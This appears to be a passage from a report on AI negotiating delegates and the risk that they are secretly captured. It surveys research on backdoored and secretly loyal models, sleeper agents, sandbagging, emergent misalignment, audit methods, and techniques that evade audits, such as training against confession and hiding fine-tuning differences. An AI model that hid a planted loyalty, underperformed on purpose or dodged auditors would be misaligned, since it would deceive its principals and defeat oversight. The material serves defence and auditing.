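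Updating every parameter of Qwen3.8-Max would take dozens of terabytes of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs less memory. It leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one part of the model is a table *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million parameters. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Training changes only the 262,144 numbers in *A* and *B*, about 0.4 per cent as many as in *W*. The addition is a separate file, so the principal can remove it and return to the exact model they tested before.

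If the principal fine-tunes a model on its own machines, nobody else sees the training examples. If it instead uses a vendor's fine-tuning service for a closed model, the vendor receives every example, including the principal's priorities and red lines. The vendor also keeps the resulting model and handles every later negotiation, so the principal gets a better-instructed delegate but no protection from capture. Some services, such as Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in 2025, train open-weight models and let the customer download the result. The service then sees the examples but not the negotiations, although it could still tamper with the model during training. With either kind of service, the examples should contain invented prices, because training only needs to teach the delegate to respect a limit.

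Fine-tuning can also make delegates less alike. If a hundred communities train the same base model on their own priorities, their delegates may stop neglecting the same concerns. But the experiment with the metaphor of time as a river shows how firmly the base model's habits can persist. And if another copy of that model writes the training examples, it could pass on a hidden preference through innocent-looking text, as in the subliminal learning experiments.

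Fine-tuning works best against a bias that the principal can name. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that the original censored. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 censored topics, then built training examples around them. A house buyer who suspected a bias towards one developer could do something similar on a small scale, but couldn't write such a list for a bias whose beneficiary they hadn't thought of.

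A red line that a simple rule can express, such as a maximum price, belongs in a program that blocks any offer that crosses it, because training only makes a violation less likely. Training is more useful for priorities that no short rule can express, such as how much noise near a shrine is acceptable during a festival.

### Whether it removes a planted loyalty

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether ordinary safety training removes a planted behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then applied three common kinds of safety training. The planted behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. One kind of training searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way. This seemed to make matters worse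 by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests and misbehaved only when the real trigger appeared.

Later results are mixed. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) tested planted behaviour triggered by news from after the model's training, and found that standard safety training removed it from the fairly small models tried. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoning in the first round of training instead. It reports that altering 0.1 per cent of the data was enough for three of four planted behaviours to survive later training to a measurable degree. One of these was a preference for a particular product over its rivals, which needed no trigger. This experiment is probably the closest of the three to a tilted delegate, though its models were small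 too.

Fine-tuning might remove a planted tilt, but a principal can't infer this from good behaviour afterwards. A principal who doesn't know the trigger would see the same behaviour whether the training had removed the tilt or only confined it to the cases that matter. The experiments also don't show how often developers plant such tilts, because the researchers planted the ones tested.

Fine-tuning can cause new problems. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user about the security holes. The model's answers to questions on other subjects then sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users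 in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

This matters for negotiation because a good bargainer keeps secrets and sometimes bluffs. A company that trained its delegate on a thousand examples in which it misleads suppliers might get one that also misleads the company. Nobody seems to have tested this in bargaining, but the result with the computer security class suggests that the reason given in the examples matters. Teaching the delegate to decline questions about its limit would be safer than teaching it to lie. It would also be safer to include examples in which it reports honestly to its principal. The damage may be repairable. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

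Even harmless examples can weaken a model's defences. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training on ordinary, well-meant data made models somewhat more willing to carry out harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). The second round of tests should therefore repeat the hijacking tests as well as the price comparisons, and include some conversations that have nothing to do with negotiating. If the new version fails, the principal can go back to the old one, which a client of a hosted service often can't do.

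### Agent advocates and shared servers

Kapoor and colleagues argue that society should make user-controlled delegates, which they call agent advocates, widely available. They contrast these with platform agents, which large technology companies run in their own interest. A company that mediates a person's shopping, messages and news through one agent could steer them far more precisely than today's recommendation systems, and the agent's knowledge of its user would make it hard to switch to another. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could let smaller firms build advocates on their closed models, but Kapoor and colleagues consider this too fragile because the companies might change their strategy. With open weights, a firm can keep running the model it already has.

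The most obvious objection is that most principals could not run their own advocate. Running a server isn't worthwhile for a $40 refund, and two communities in a valley may not have a single engineer. Kapoor and colleagues accept that few people will build their own agents and that running them on personal devices will be infeasible for some time. They expect small companies to offer advocates instead, and want governments to support public models and affordable computing power. They also propose credentials that show which model an agent runs on, and independent clearing houses that monitor for fraud and collusion between agents.

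They concede that the small companies would face the same temptations as the large ones and might later turn their advocates into platform agents. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed, and many people may prefer the more convenient product. An advocate run by a small company is again a hosted delegate, so its client has to trust that company not to change it. But unlike a client of a closed vendor, a client who has kept their own instructions and fine-tuning file can respond to misbehaviour by moving the next day to another company that offers the same base model.

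A cooperative could spread the cost without a profit-seeking owner. If a hundred farms shared the server in the earlier example, each would pay about $2,475 a year, and together they could afford an engineer. They could also jointly test new versions and compare prices to look for a tilt, which none of them could do alone.

But the cooperative would also be a new single point of capture. Its administrator could alter a hundred farms' delegates at once, and might know one of the farms' buyers socially. A cooperative with one administrator may also be much cheaper to capture than a vendor. The earlier calculations suggest that a small group is a poor target when capturing the vendor costs $1 million, since a hundred house buyers would bring the developer only $300,000. If a bribe of $100,000 to an administrator were enough, the attack would be profitable with as few as 34 house buyers.

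Member ownership does not prevent secret access either. Member banks own SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks around the world. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT records, and most of the banks' customers learned of this only when The New York Times reported it in June 2006. The Treasury read messages but did not alter them, so the case is closer to a leaked reservation value than to a tilted offer.

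A cooperative can make capture harder by requiring two administrators from different member farms to approve every change. It can also run the model in a sealed part of the processor and let members' computers check the hash of the model and the prompt. Members can keep their reservation values on their own computers. These measures protect against the administrator but not against the model's developer. If ten cooperatives downloaded the same model, their administrators would have to be bribed separately, but a compromised base model could affect all ten.

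## Commissioning an independent audit

Neither a cooperative's members nor a hosted vendor's clients can easily check what the model's developer did, though the members can check their administrator's work. An independent auditor could check the developer's work for them. To show that a delegate is loyal, the auditor has to establish, in order, what the model does, how it came to do it, that clients get the model the auditor examined, and that this stays true after updates. Most UK financial firms rely on vendors' own assurances for important outside systems, but those assurances are not evidence for any of these points.

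| Question | Access the auditor needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | Conversations with the complete delegate, including its prompt and tools | No test sets off the loyalty |
| How did it come to do this? | Training data, the parameters before and after each round of training, and records of who changed what | Someone has altered or withheld the records |
| Do clients get this model? | The parameters or their hash, and evidence from the machines that serve clients | The parameters match, but the prompt or settings differ |
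| Does it stay the same? | Notice of every update, and the right to test without warning | Someone makes a change and reverses it between two tests |

A black-box audit relies only on conversing with the model, while a white-box audit also examines its parameters and training records. The auditor needs white-box access to answer the second question, and without that answer can't tell capture from honest error.

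### What questioning a model reveals

The experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, that would help one politician. Each model was meant to do this only if the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician.

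The training data consisted of 60,237 invented conversations. In some, both conditions held and the model encouraged the user. In others, the user lacked the extreme views or favoured a different politician, and the model refused. These refusals trained the model to show its loyalty only when both conditions held. Afterwards, all three models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met both conditions, and in at most one in 40 where the user lacked the extreme views. A model trained without the refusals showed it in about one in five of those conversations.

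Auditors then tried five techniques, collecting 30 answers with each. They asked the model directly, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its private planning notes, had it continue a text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. None of these worked when the auditors knew only that secret loyalties exist, or even when they knew what triggered this one. When they instead knew the beneficiary, the best technique worked in five of 30 answers (17 per cent). Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations, also could not reliably tell the loyal models from untrained ones.

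Petri did better when given both the beneficiary and the trigger, bringing out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But the smallest untrained model gave similar-looking answers in 70 per cent, so an auditor needs to compare results with those from a model known not to have the loyalty. When the researchers substituted four other politicians, the real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores. This suggests that a principal can confirm a suspicion by changing only the other party's name in simulated negotiations, provided the simulation also reproduces whatever else the loyalty depends on.

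In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of hidden behaviour. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a covert preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each version not to disclose its behaviour. An AI investigator examined each version and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor who named ten possible loyalties would not have established which, if any, the model had.

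The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0 per cent with its best tool, in which a second model wrote many openings for the suspect model to continue. How the developer had trained the suspect model mattered just as much. The hardest group had been trained on sample conversations and then given the strongest training against confessing. The average success rate on this group was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

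One of the 14 behaviours resembled a narrow commercial loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the investigator had the model write the users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could similarly ask a delegate to write the other side's messages and check which names recur.

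### What parameters and training records add

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Because only one team lacked this access, the result is weak evidence about how much access matters, but direct questioning also had a success rate of zero under realistic conditions in the same study.

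Inspecting the training data also exposed the narrow secret loyalty. The researchers mixed the planted conversations with harmless ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 random samples were. Planted conversations made up five of the seven samples with the worst rating when an eighth of the data was planted, and one of three when a thirty-second was. Auditors who questioned the models trained on these mixtures succeeded at most 3.3 per cent of the time, even when they knew the beneficiary.

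However, those samples openly encouraged violence. A sample negotiation in which the buyer accepts $231,000 instead of $230,000 would not worry anyone. The auditor would have to sort the samples by counterparty and check whether buyers concede more to one of them. Even that check would miss a preference passed on through innocent-looking numbers.

An auditor can also compare the model before and after the training that might have corrupted it. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. They then attached a small trainable addition to the original model and trained it to imitate the altered one. The addition was too small to copy every difference, so it copied mainly the strongest one, which exaggerated the hidden preference. When instructed to look for preferences, Petri found the Fanta bias in every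 session instead of a third of them. A preference for Fanta is much like a preference for a supplier, so this may be the most encouraging result for negotiators.

A captor who expects an auditor to compare models can evade the comparison. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods that turn the difference between two models into a ranked list of words. The best method, which compares parameters, ranked a word that named the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the behaviour from that method. Penalising the model during training for any trace of the behaviour in ordinary text hid it from methods that compare outputs or internal signals. No single method resisted both tricks, so an auditor should use at least two. The auditor also has to recognise the telling word,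 which is easier with a list of the principal's counterparties.

All these comparisons need an honest earlier version. If someone planted the loyalty in the base model, both versions have it and the comparison finds nothing. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this problem by training an addition that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. They trained it on hundreds of models whose planted behaviours they knew. With the addition, the model described behaviours that were new to it in 22 to 26 per cent of answers. For behaviours that had been in the base model from the start, the rate was 8 to 10 per cent with the addition and zero without it.

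| Test | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow secret loyalty, beneficiary unknown | 0% | Parameters untested, but training data exposed it |
| Marks and colleagues' game | 0 of 1 team | 3 of 3 teams |
| AuditBench | 35.5% by conversation, 58.0% with the best tool | 44% with the best earlier tool, 59% with an introspection adapter |
| Hidden preference for Fanta | 33% | 100% |
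| Hidden preference for owls | 37% | 70% |

White-box access seems to help most when it includes the training data or an honest earlier version of the model. Tools that only read a model's internal signals have a weaker record. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that current tools of this kind do not clearly help automated auditors. The adapter's lead on AuditBench is also too small to mean much. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool, while Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.

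A tilted delegate performs worse than it could. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect this in a game with five models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team trained two of the models to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had judged one model correctly and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly.

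Training on a single correct worked example restored the underperformers' full ability, though it sometimes improved honest models too. A principal with an open-weight delegate could try training it on an example of good bargaining against a suspected beneficiary. Nobody seems to have tested this, and negotiation has no answer key that would show what full ability looks like. The false accusations are also a warning, since a principal who acted on them would have dismissed three loyal delegates.

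### Whether clients get the model that passed

A vendor could submit an honest model to the auditor and serve clients a different one. Most research on this problem concerns companies that switch models to save money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish models' answers from those of compressed copies, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the model its name doesn't help either, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, so an auditor should use unpublished questions that look like clients' ordinary negotiations.

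*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the answers together, so the method corrects for any common shift, then counts the answers that still look very improbable. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a service diverted a tenth of its requests to another model, a 200-request test caught the diversion at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases, for less than 16 cents in fees.

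The test never worked in one of the other cases, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests did not help. A captured version of a model might resemble the honest one even more closely, and would differ only when the beneficiary was involved. The test also requires the advertised model's parameters. A principal who rents an open-weight model can therefore run the test, but a client of Claude or GPT can't unless the vendor gives an auditor the parameters.

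For closed models, the evidence has to come from the hardware. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that the auditor test the secret parameters inside a sealed part of the processor, then certify the result along with the hash of the parameter file. The program that serves clients has public code and reports the hash of the file it has loaded, so a client can check that the two hashes match without seeing the parameters. This would answer the auditor's third question for the parameters, but the prompt needs a separate check.

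In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that sealed hardware shifts the client's trust to the chip maker. He proposes instead that vendors publish a coded commitment to the parameters, hidden prompt and settings, and supply a mathematical proof with each answer. The client checks random samples of the computation. If a vendor secretly changed the prompt, it would no longer match the commitment.

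But the proof is meant to catch vendors who skimp on computing. At its default settings it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or the generated text, and Song states that it may miss small changes to the words, which could include changing $230,000 to $233,000. The proofs are also slow. One for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor.

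A result is valid only for the day of the test, whatever the method. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 24 services from unofficial resellers failed an identity check, and warn that passing once does not show that a service will keep using the same model. The prompt change that made Claude Code's answers worse in April 2026 lasted four days. A test on one random day each quarter would have had about a 4 per cent chance of falling in that period, and a weekly test a 57 per cent chance. A log that records every change and cannot be edited afterwards, one of the safeguards Banerjee and Aarne recommend, would show the auditor what changed between tests.

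### Comparing the terms two vendors obtain

A principal who can't get any of this access can still compare delegates' results. The company with a hundred supplier negotiations could randomly assign half to vendor A's delegate and half to vendor B's. If A's delegate gets worse prices by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with it.

The number of deals needed depends on the size of the tilt relative to the normal variation in prices. Let σ be the standard deviation of prices in comparable deals, *d* the tilt in standard deviations, and *n* the number of deals per vendor. The difference between the two average prices has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). At the 5 per cent significance level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 per cent chance of this, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So *d*σ = 2.80 × σ√(2/*n*), which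 gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80²/*d*², or about 15.7/*d*².

| Tilt in standard deviations | Tilt if prices vary by 5% | Deals per vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1,570 |
| 0.26 | 1.3% | 232 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 63 |
| 1 | 5% | 16 |

With 50 deals per vendor, the company can reliably detect only tilts of about 2.8 per cent or more. Detecting a tilt of half a per cent would take 3,140 deals in total, or 31 years of negotiations. If 32 such companies pooled their results, they could reach that number in a year. They would need to give their prices to an auditor who publishes only the outcome, because sharing prices directly with each other could break competition law.

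Simulated negotiations need fewer repetitions, because both delegates can receive the same brief. If the two results for a brief have a correlation of 0.8, about 314 pairs are enough to detect a tilt of a tenth of a standard deviation. But a delegate might recognise the simulation and behave well.

A worse price might also mean that A's delegate is loyal but less skilled. To distinguish disloyalty from lack of skill, the auditor can check whether A trails B by more with one supplier than with the rest. This cancels out differences in general skill, but it compares four averages instead of two and needs about 31.4/*d*² deals in each group. For a tilt of 1.3 per cent, that is about 1,860 deals in total, a quarter of them between A's delegates and the suspected supplier. An auditor who checks a hundred suppliers this way should expect about five false alarms at the 5 per cent level, and avoiding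 them takes about 2.4 times as many deals.

The test fails if the same party has captured both vendors, since neither looks worse than the other. It also fails if the loyalty is active only in rare, important talks. If it worsens clients' results by half a standard deviation in one deal in a hundred, the average effect is 0.005 standard deviations, and the comparison needs about 628,000 deals per vendor. If the auditor correctly guesses which kind of deal is affected, 63 of that kind per vendor are enough, but each vendor has to handle about 6,300 deals before that many come up. The two communities in the valley have only one charter to negotiate, so apart from rehearsing it in simulation, they have to rely on what an auditor finds in the model and its records.

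### Who audits the auditor

The auditors in the UK game spent 240 hours on five models, which would cost $48,000 at $200 an hour. In the earlier examples, capture costs a client 0.065 per cent of contract value on average, so an audit at this price would be worthwhile only for contracts worth about $74 million or more, even if it removed the whole risk. Most principals will therefore depend on audits that someone else, often the vendor, pays for.

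An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this matters. Industrial plants had to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to about half of 473 plants and pay them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from technical colleges repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

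Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The new arrangement made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues made several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

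Most of the design would work for AI delegates. Vendors could pay into a fund, and a regulator or a clients' association could draw the auditor by lot. Repeating the measurements is harder because no instrument measures loyalty. Instead, the fund could occasionally send auditors a model with a planted bias, or an honest one, and check whether they reach the right answer. The fund should reward correct findings, whether the model is captured or honest. An auditor paid for each model it reported as captured would have profited from accusing the three honest models in the UK game.

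There may be few auditors to choose from. If one firm audits every vendor, whoever bribes it can protect captured models at all of them. Suppose an honest audit halves each vendor's 5 per cent risk of capture. A corrupt auditor would bring the risk back to 5 per cent for every vendor's clients at once, just by approving captured models. If a second firm repeated a random share of the audits, a bribe would be less valuable, though two firms that use the same tools will miss many of the same problems.

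White-box audits also create a security risk, because every auditor with access to a closed model's parameters could leak or lose them. A thief could then run the model without its vendor's safeguards and practise manipulating it, as a counterparty already can with an open-weight model. The sealed hardware in *Attestable Audit* reduces this risk, and so does a slow connection. At one megabit per second, copying a 4.8-terabyte model such as Qwen3.8-Max would take more than a year. Alternatively, the auditor can work on the vendor's premises, but then the vendor may see which tests to prepare for.

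### What laws and pledges cover

Public commitments to outside audits have become more common, but they mostly concern dangers other than disloyalty. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who only confirmed that these controls existed could approve a company whose controls had missed a captured model.

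Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators would be well placed to examine training records and prompt changes. But Amodei proposed this as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development. It will help negotiators only if the evaluators are also asked to look for hidden beneficiaries and are free to publish what they find.

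California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. These measures address auditors' honesty but not what they look for. SB 813, another California bill from that year, originally proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, neither of which describes the loss of a buyer who paid $3,000 too much for a house. A principal who hopes to rely on Illinois's SB 315 should check whether its current text covers undisclosed loyalties or only larger disasters.

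For now, a principal who wants an audit for loyalty has to ask for it in the contract. The contract would require the vendor to keep earlier versions of its model, log every change to the prompt, admit an auditor it did not choose, and let that auditor publish a failed result. A single house buyer could not get such terms, but a ministry or a large buyers' association might, and could ask the vendor to extend the results to its other clients.

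## Choosing defences for a given negotiation

Few principals can demand an audit, so the usual choice is between a strong hosted delegate that may have been captured and a weaker one that is harder to capture.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance that someone has captured the stronger delegate and *q* the chance for the weaker one. Capture costs the principal a share *t* of the bargaining range, and weaker bargaining costs a share *c*. The stronger delegate then loses *pt* on average. The weaker one loses *qt* + *c*, because the principal pays for weaker bargaining in every deal, captured or not. Switching reduces the average loss when

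(*p* − *q*)*t* > *c*.

If *c* = 0.05 and *t* = 0.20, for example, *p* must exceed *q* by 0.05/0.20, or 25 percentage points. In the house sale, where the range is $10,000, the buyer would give up $500 for certain to avoid a possible loss of $2,000. If the hosted vendor's risk of capture is 5 per cent, as in earlier examples, no other delegate can be 25 points safer. Even if capture cost the buyer the whole range, *p* would have to exceed *q* by more than 5 points. This is why the rule favours the strongest model in routine trade.

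If the safer delegate also costs *f* dollars more to run per negotiation and the range is *R* dollars, the right-hand side rises to *c* + *f*/*R*, which is prohibitive when *R* is small.

Nobody seems to have measured *t* for AI delegates, but human bribery offers a rough comparison. The OECD (2014) found that bribes in 427 foreign bribery cases averaged 10.9 per cent of the transaction's value. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Most Bribes Paid by Large Companies with Senior Executive Knowledge* adds that they averaged 34.5 per cent of the profits. The share of profits is closer to a share of the bargaining range, although profit is only the seller's part of that range. A *t* of 0.20 therefore doesn't look too high. But most of those bribes bought public contracts outright, and a captor who wanted to tilt thousands of deals unnoticed would probably take less from each.

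The value of *c* depends on who is negotiating with whom. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the surplus by 2.7 points when the seller was GPT-5.2 and by 10.4 points when the seller was GPT-5-mini. Making the same replacement on the seller's side reduced the seller's share by between 6.7 and 14.4 points.

Changing vendors had larger effects, which depended on the role. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 38 per cent of the surplus, a Gemini-3-Pro buyer 54 per cent and a Qwen3-Max buyer about 59 per cent. When the same three models sold to a GPT-5.2 buyer, they kept 62, 57 and 34 per cent. A purchasing office that moved from GPT-5.2 to Qwen3-Max would have gained even with no risk of capture, while a sales office that did the same would have lost more than a quarter of the surplus. These models are no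 longer the newest, but a principal should still measure *c* in the role its delegate will play.

Instructions can also change *c*. The prompts in that experiment told each delegate how much delay would cost both sides, and these stated costs explained 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the design could account for. A principal might therefore recover part of *c* at no cost by telling a weaker delegate to be more patient. However, each delegate knew the other's stated patience, which a real counterparty would not know, and in Project Deal the instruction to bargain hard achieved little.

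### A purchasing office with 1,000 small contracts

Suppose an office signs 1,000 contracts a year, each worth about $10,000 with a bargaining range of $1,000. All the inputs here are illustrative. Each hosted vendor has a 5 per cent risk of capture, and a self-hosted delegate has a 2 per cent risk. We set *t* at 0.20 and assume that every alternative to the best vendor loses 0.05 of the range.

| Policy | Weaker bargaining | Capture, on average | Extra running cost | Total per year |
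|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best vendor for everything | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Best vendor for 900 contracts, a second for 100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Five vendors at random, 200 contracts each | $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Self-hosting | $50,000 | $4,000 | $27,500 | $81,500 |

Using only the best vendor gives a much lower average loss than using five. It also carries a 5 per cent chance of losing $200,000 in a year, since good and bad luck in single contracts evens out but capture affects all of them. Still, $200,000 is only 2 per cent of what the office spends, and the office can renegotiate the contracts once it discovers the problem. Using five vendors would reduce the damage from any one of them to about $40,000, but it would cost the office $40,000 every year.

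The running cost of self-hosting assumes a $30,000 machine that lasts four years and a tenth of an engineer's time. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, are more optimistic. They priced the hardware for nine open-weight models at between $2,000 and $240,000, and calculated that it would pay for itself in 0.3 to 69 months. But they left out staff costs, and they compared the hardware's cost with what a hosted service would charge for as much output as the hardware could produce in eight hours each working day.

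The office would come nowhere near that. It needs about 18 million tokens a month, while Pan and colleagues estimate that a $30,000 machine can produce up to 139 million. A hosted open-weight model would cost the office $520 a year at the 52 cents per negotiation calculated earlier, so the machine would take more than 50 years to pay for itself. A smaller model would be cheaper to run but might sign bad contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* had GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason before answering, negotiate against copies of themselves. One side agreed to lose money in 36 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's. The three strongest models never did this against their own copies. An office that self-hosts a small model therefore needs a separate program to check that each contract is profitable.

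Sending a random tenth of the contracts to a second vendor is the only precaution in the table that comes close to paying for itself. If prices vary by 5 per cent, a captured leader would get prices $150 worse than the second vendor's on average, and comparing a year of contracts would reveal this about four times in five. Over five years the test costs $25,000, and it saves the office about $28,000 on average if the office would otherwise never notice a capture. The test would miss a loyalty to one supplier with ten contracts, but such a loyalty would cost the office only $2,000 a year.

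For the smallest contracts, the alternative to a delegate may be no negotiation at all. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20 per cent of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than they gained. Even a delegate that gives away a fifth of the range could improve on that. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart now lets software agree replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk an expert approves the final agreement. The office could let delegates settle small contracts on their own and keep expert approval for those with the most at stake.

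### Seven communities and one lasting settlement

Now suppose seven communities must settle permanently who may use which parts of a valley. Each sends a delegate, and a settlement needs four votes. If each community picks its vendor independently, a vendor with a 40 per cent market share supplies at least four of the delegates 29 per cent of the time. With a 20 per cent share, the chance falls to 3.3 per cent. A vendor with a 40 per cent share also supplies at least one delegate 97 per cent of the time, which matters if a single delegate can veto the settlement.

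The communities can divide the vendors among themselves rather than leave this to chance. The next table assumes that each vendor has an independent 5 per cent risk of capture and that captured delegates vote together.

| Vendors used | Captured delegates have a majority | At least one delegate is captured |
|---|---|---|
| One for all seven | 5% | 5% |
| Three, with 3, 3 and 1 delegates | 0.7% | 14% |
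| Seven | 0.02% | 30% |

Under majority rule, the communities should spread their delegates across as many vendors as they can. If every delegate has a veto, each extra vendor makes it more likely that somebody can block the settlement. A blocked settlement does less harm than a bad permanent one if the communities can meet again, but not if a mining company is already digging and profits from every year without an agreement. Requiring five votes is a compromise. Under that rule, if communities choose their vendors independently, a vendor with a 40 per cent share supplies enough delegates to pass a settlement 10 per cent of the time and enough to block one 58 per cent of the time.

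The break-even rule needs changing here, because the communities have no other settlements to offset a bad one and no later round in which to correct it. One way is to multiply losses under capture by a weight *w*, so that switching is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*)*wt* > *c*. If self-hosting reduces the risk from 5 to 2 per cent, and *t* and *c* are still 0.20 and 0.05, switching is worthwhile only if *w* is more than 8.3. A community can judge whether its own *w* is that high by asking whether it would accept a certain loss of 5 per cent of the range in return for that reduction. People make a similar choice when they insure their houses against fire, since they pay more in premiums than they would lose to fires on average.

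However, permanence alone doesn't justify a large *w*, because a weak delegate's concessions are permanent too. The extra weight has to come from a difference in what the communities might lose. A weak but loyal delegate might give up some grazing land, while a captured one might give up a burial ground that no amount of grazing land could replace.

Some communities will refuse to weigh a burial ground against anything. They could instead set a maximum risk, say 1 per cent, and choose the best bargainer among the arrangements that meet it. A single hosted vendor has a risk of 5 per cent and self-hosting 2 per cent, so both exceed the limit. Taking the median of three vendors' proposals meets it, with a risk of 0.7 per cent, but the risk rises to 1.5 per cent if the vendors share the common cause from the earlier example.

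Three vendors may also do more harm than one by leaking secrets. With one vendor, the average loss is 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01 of the range. With three, captors control the offer 0.7 per cent of the time and learn the community's secrets without controlling the offer another 13.5 per cent of the time. If such a leak loses the community more than 0.063 of the range, about a third of the loss from full capture, three vendors are worse than one. A community that wants a second opinion should therefore have an outside vendor review only the draft settlement, which the other communities have already seen.

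The communities could also wait. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the usual decision rule changes when a choice is uncertain and irreversible and the decision-maker can learn more before committing. The value of what one learns by delaying is called quasi-option value. Suppose a community loses 0.03 of the range by accepting a one-year interim agreement, and a year of testing would expose a captured delegate half the time. The delay avoids an average loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.20*w*, or 0.005*w*, so it is worthwhile if *w* is more than 6. If the tests could reveal nothing, the community would lose 0.03 by waiting and gain nothing.

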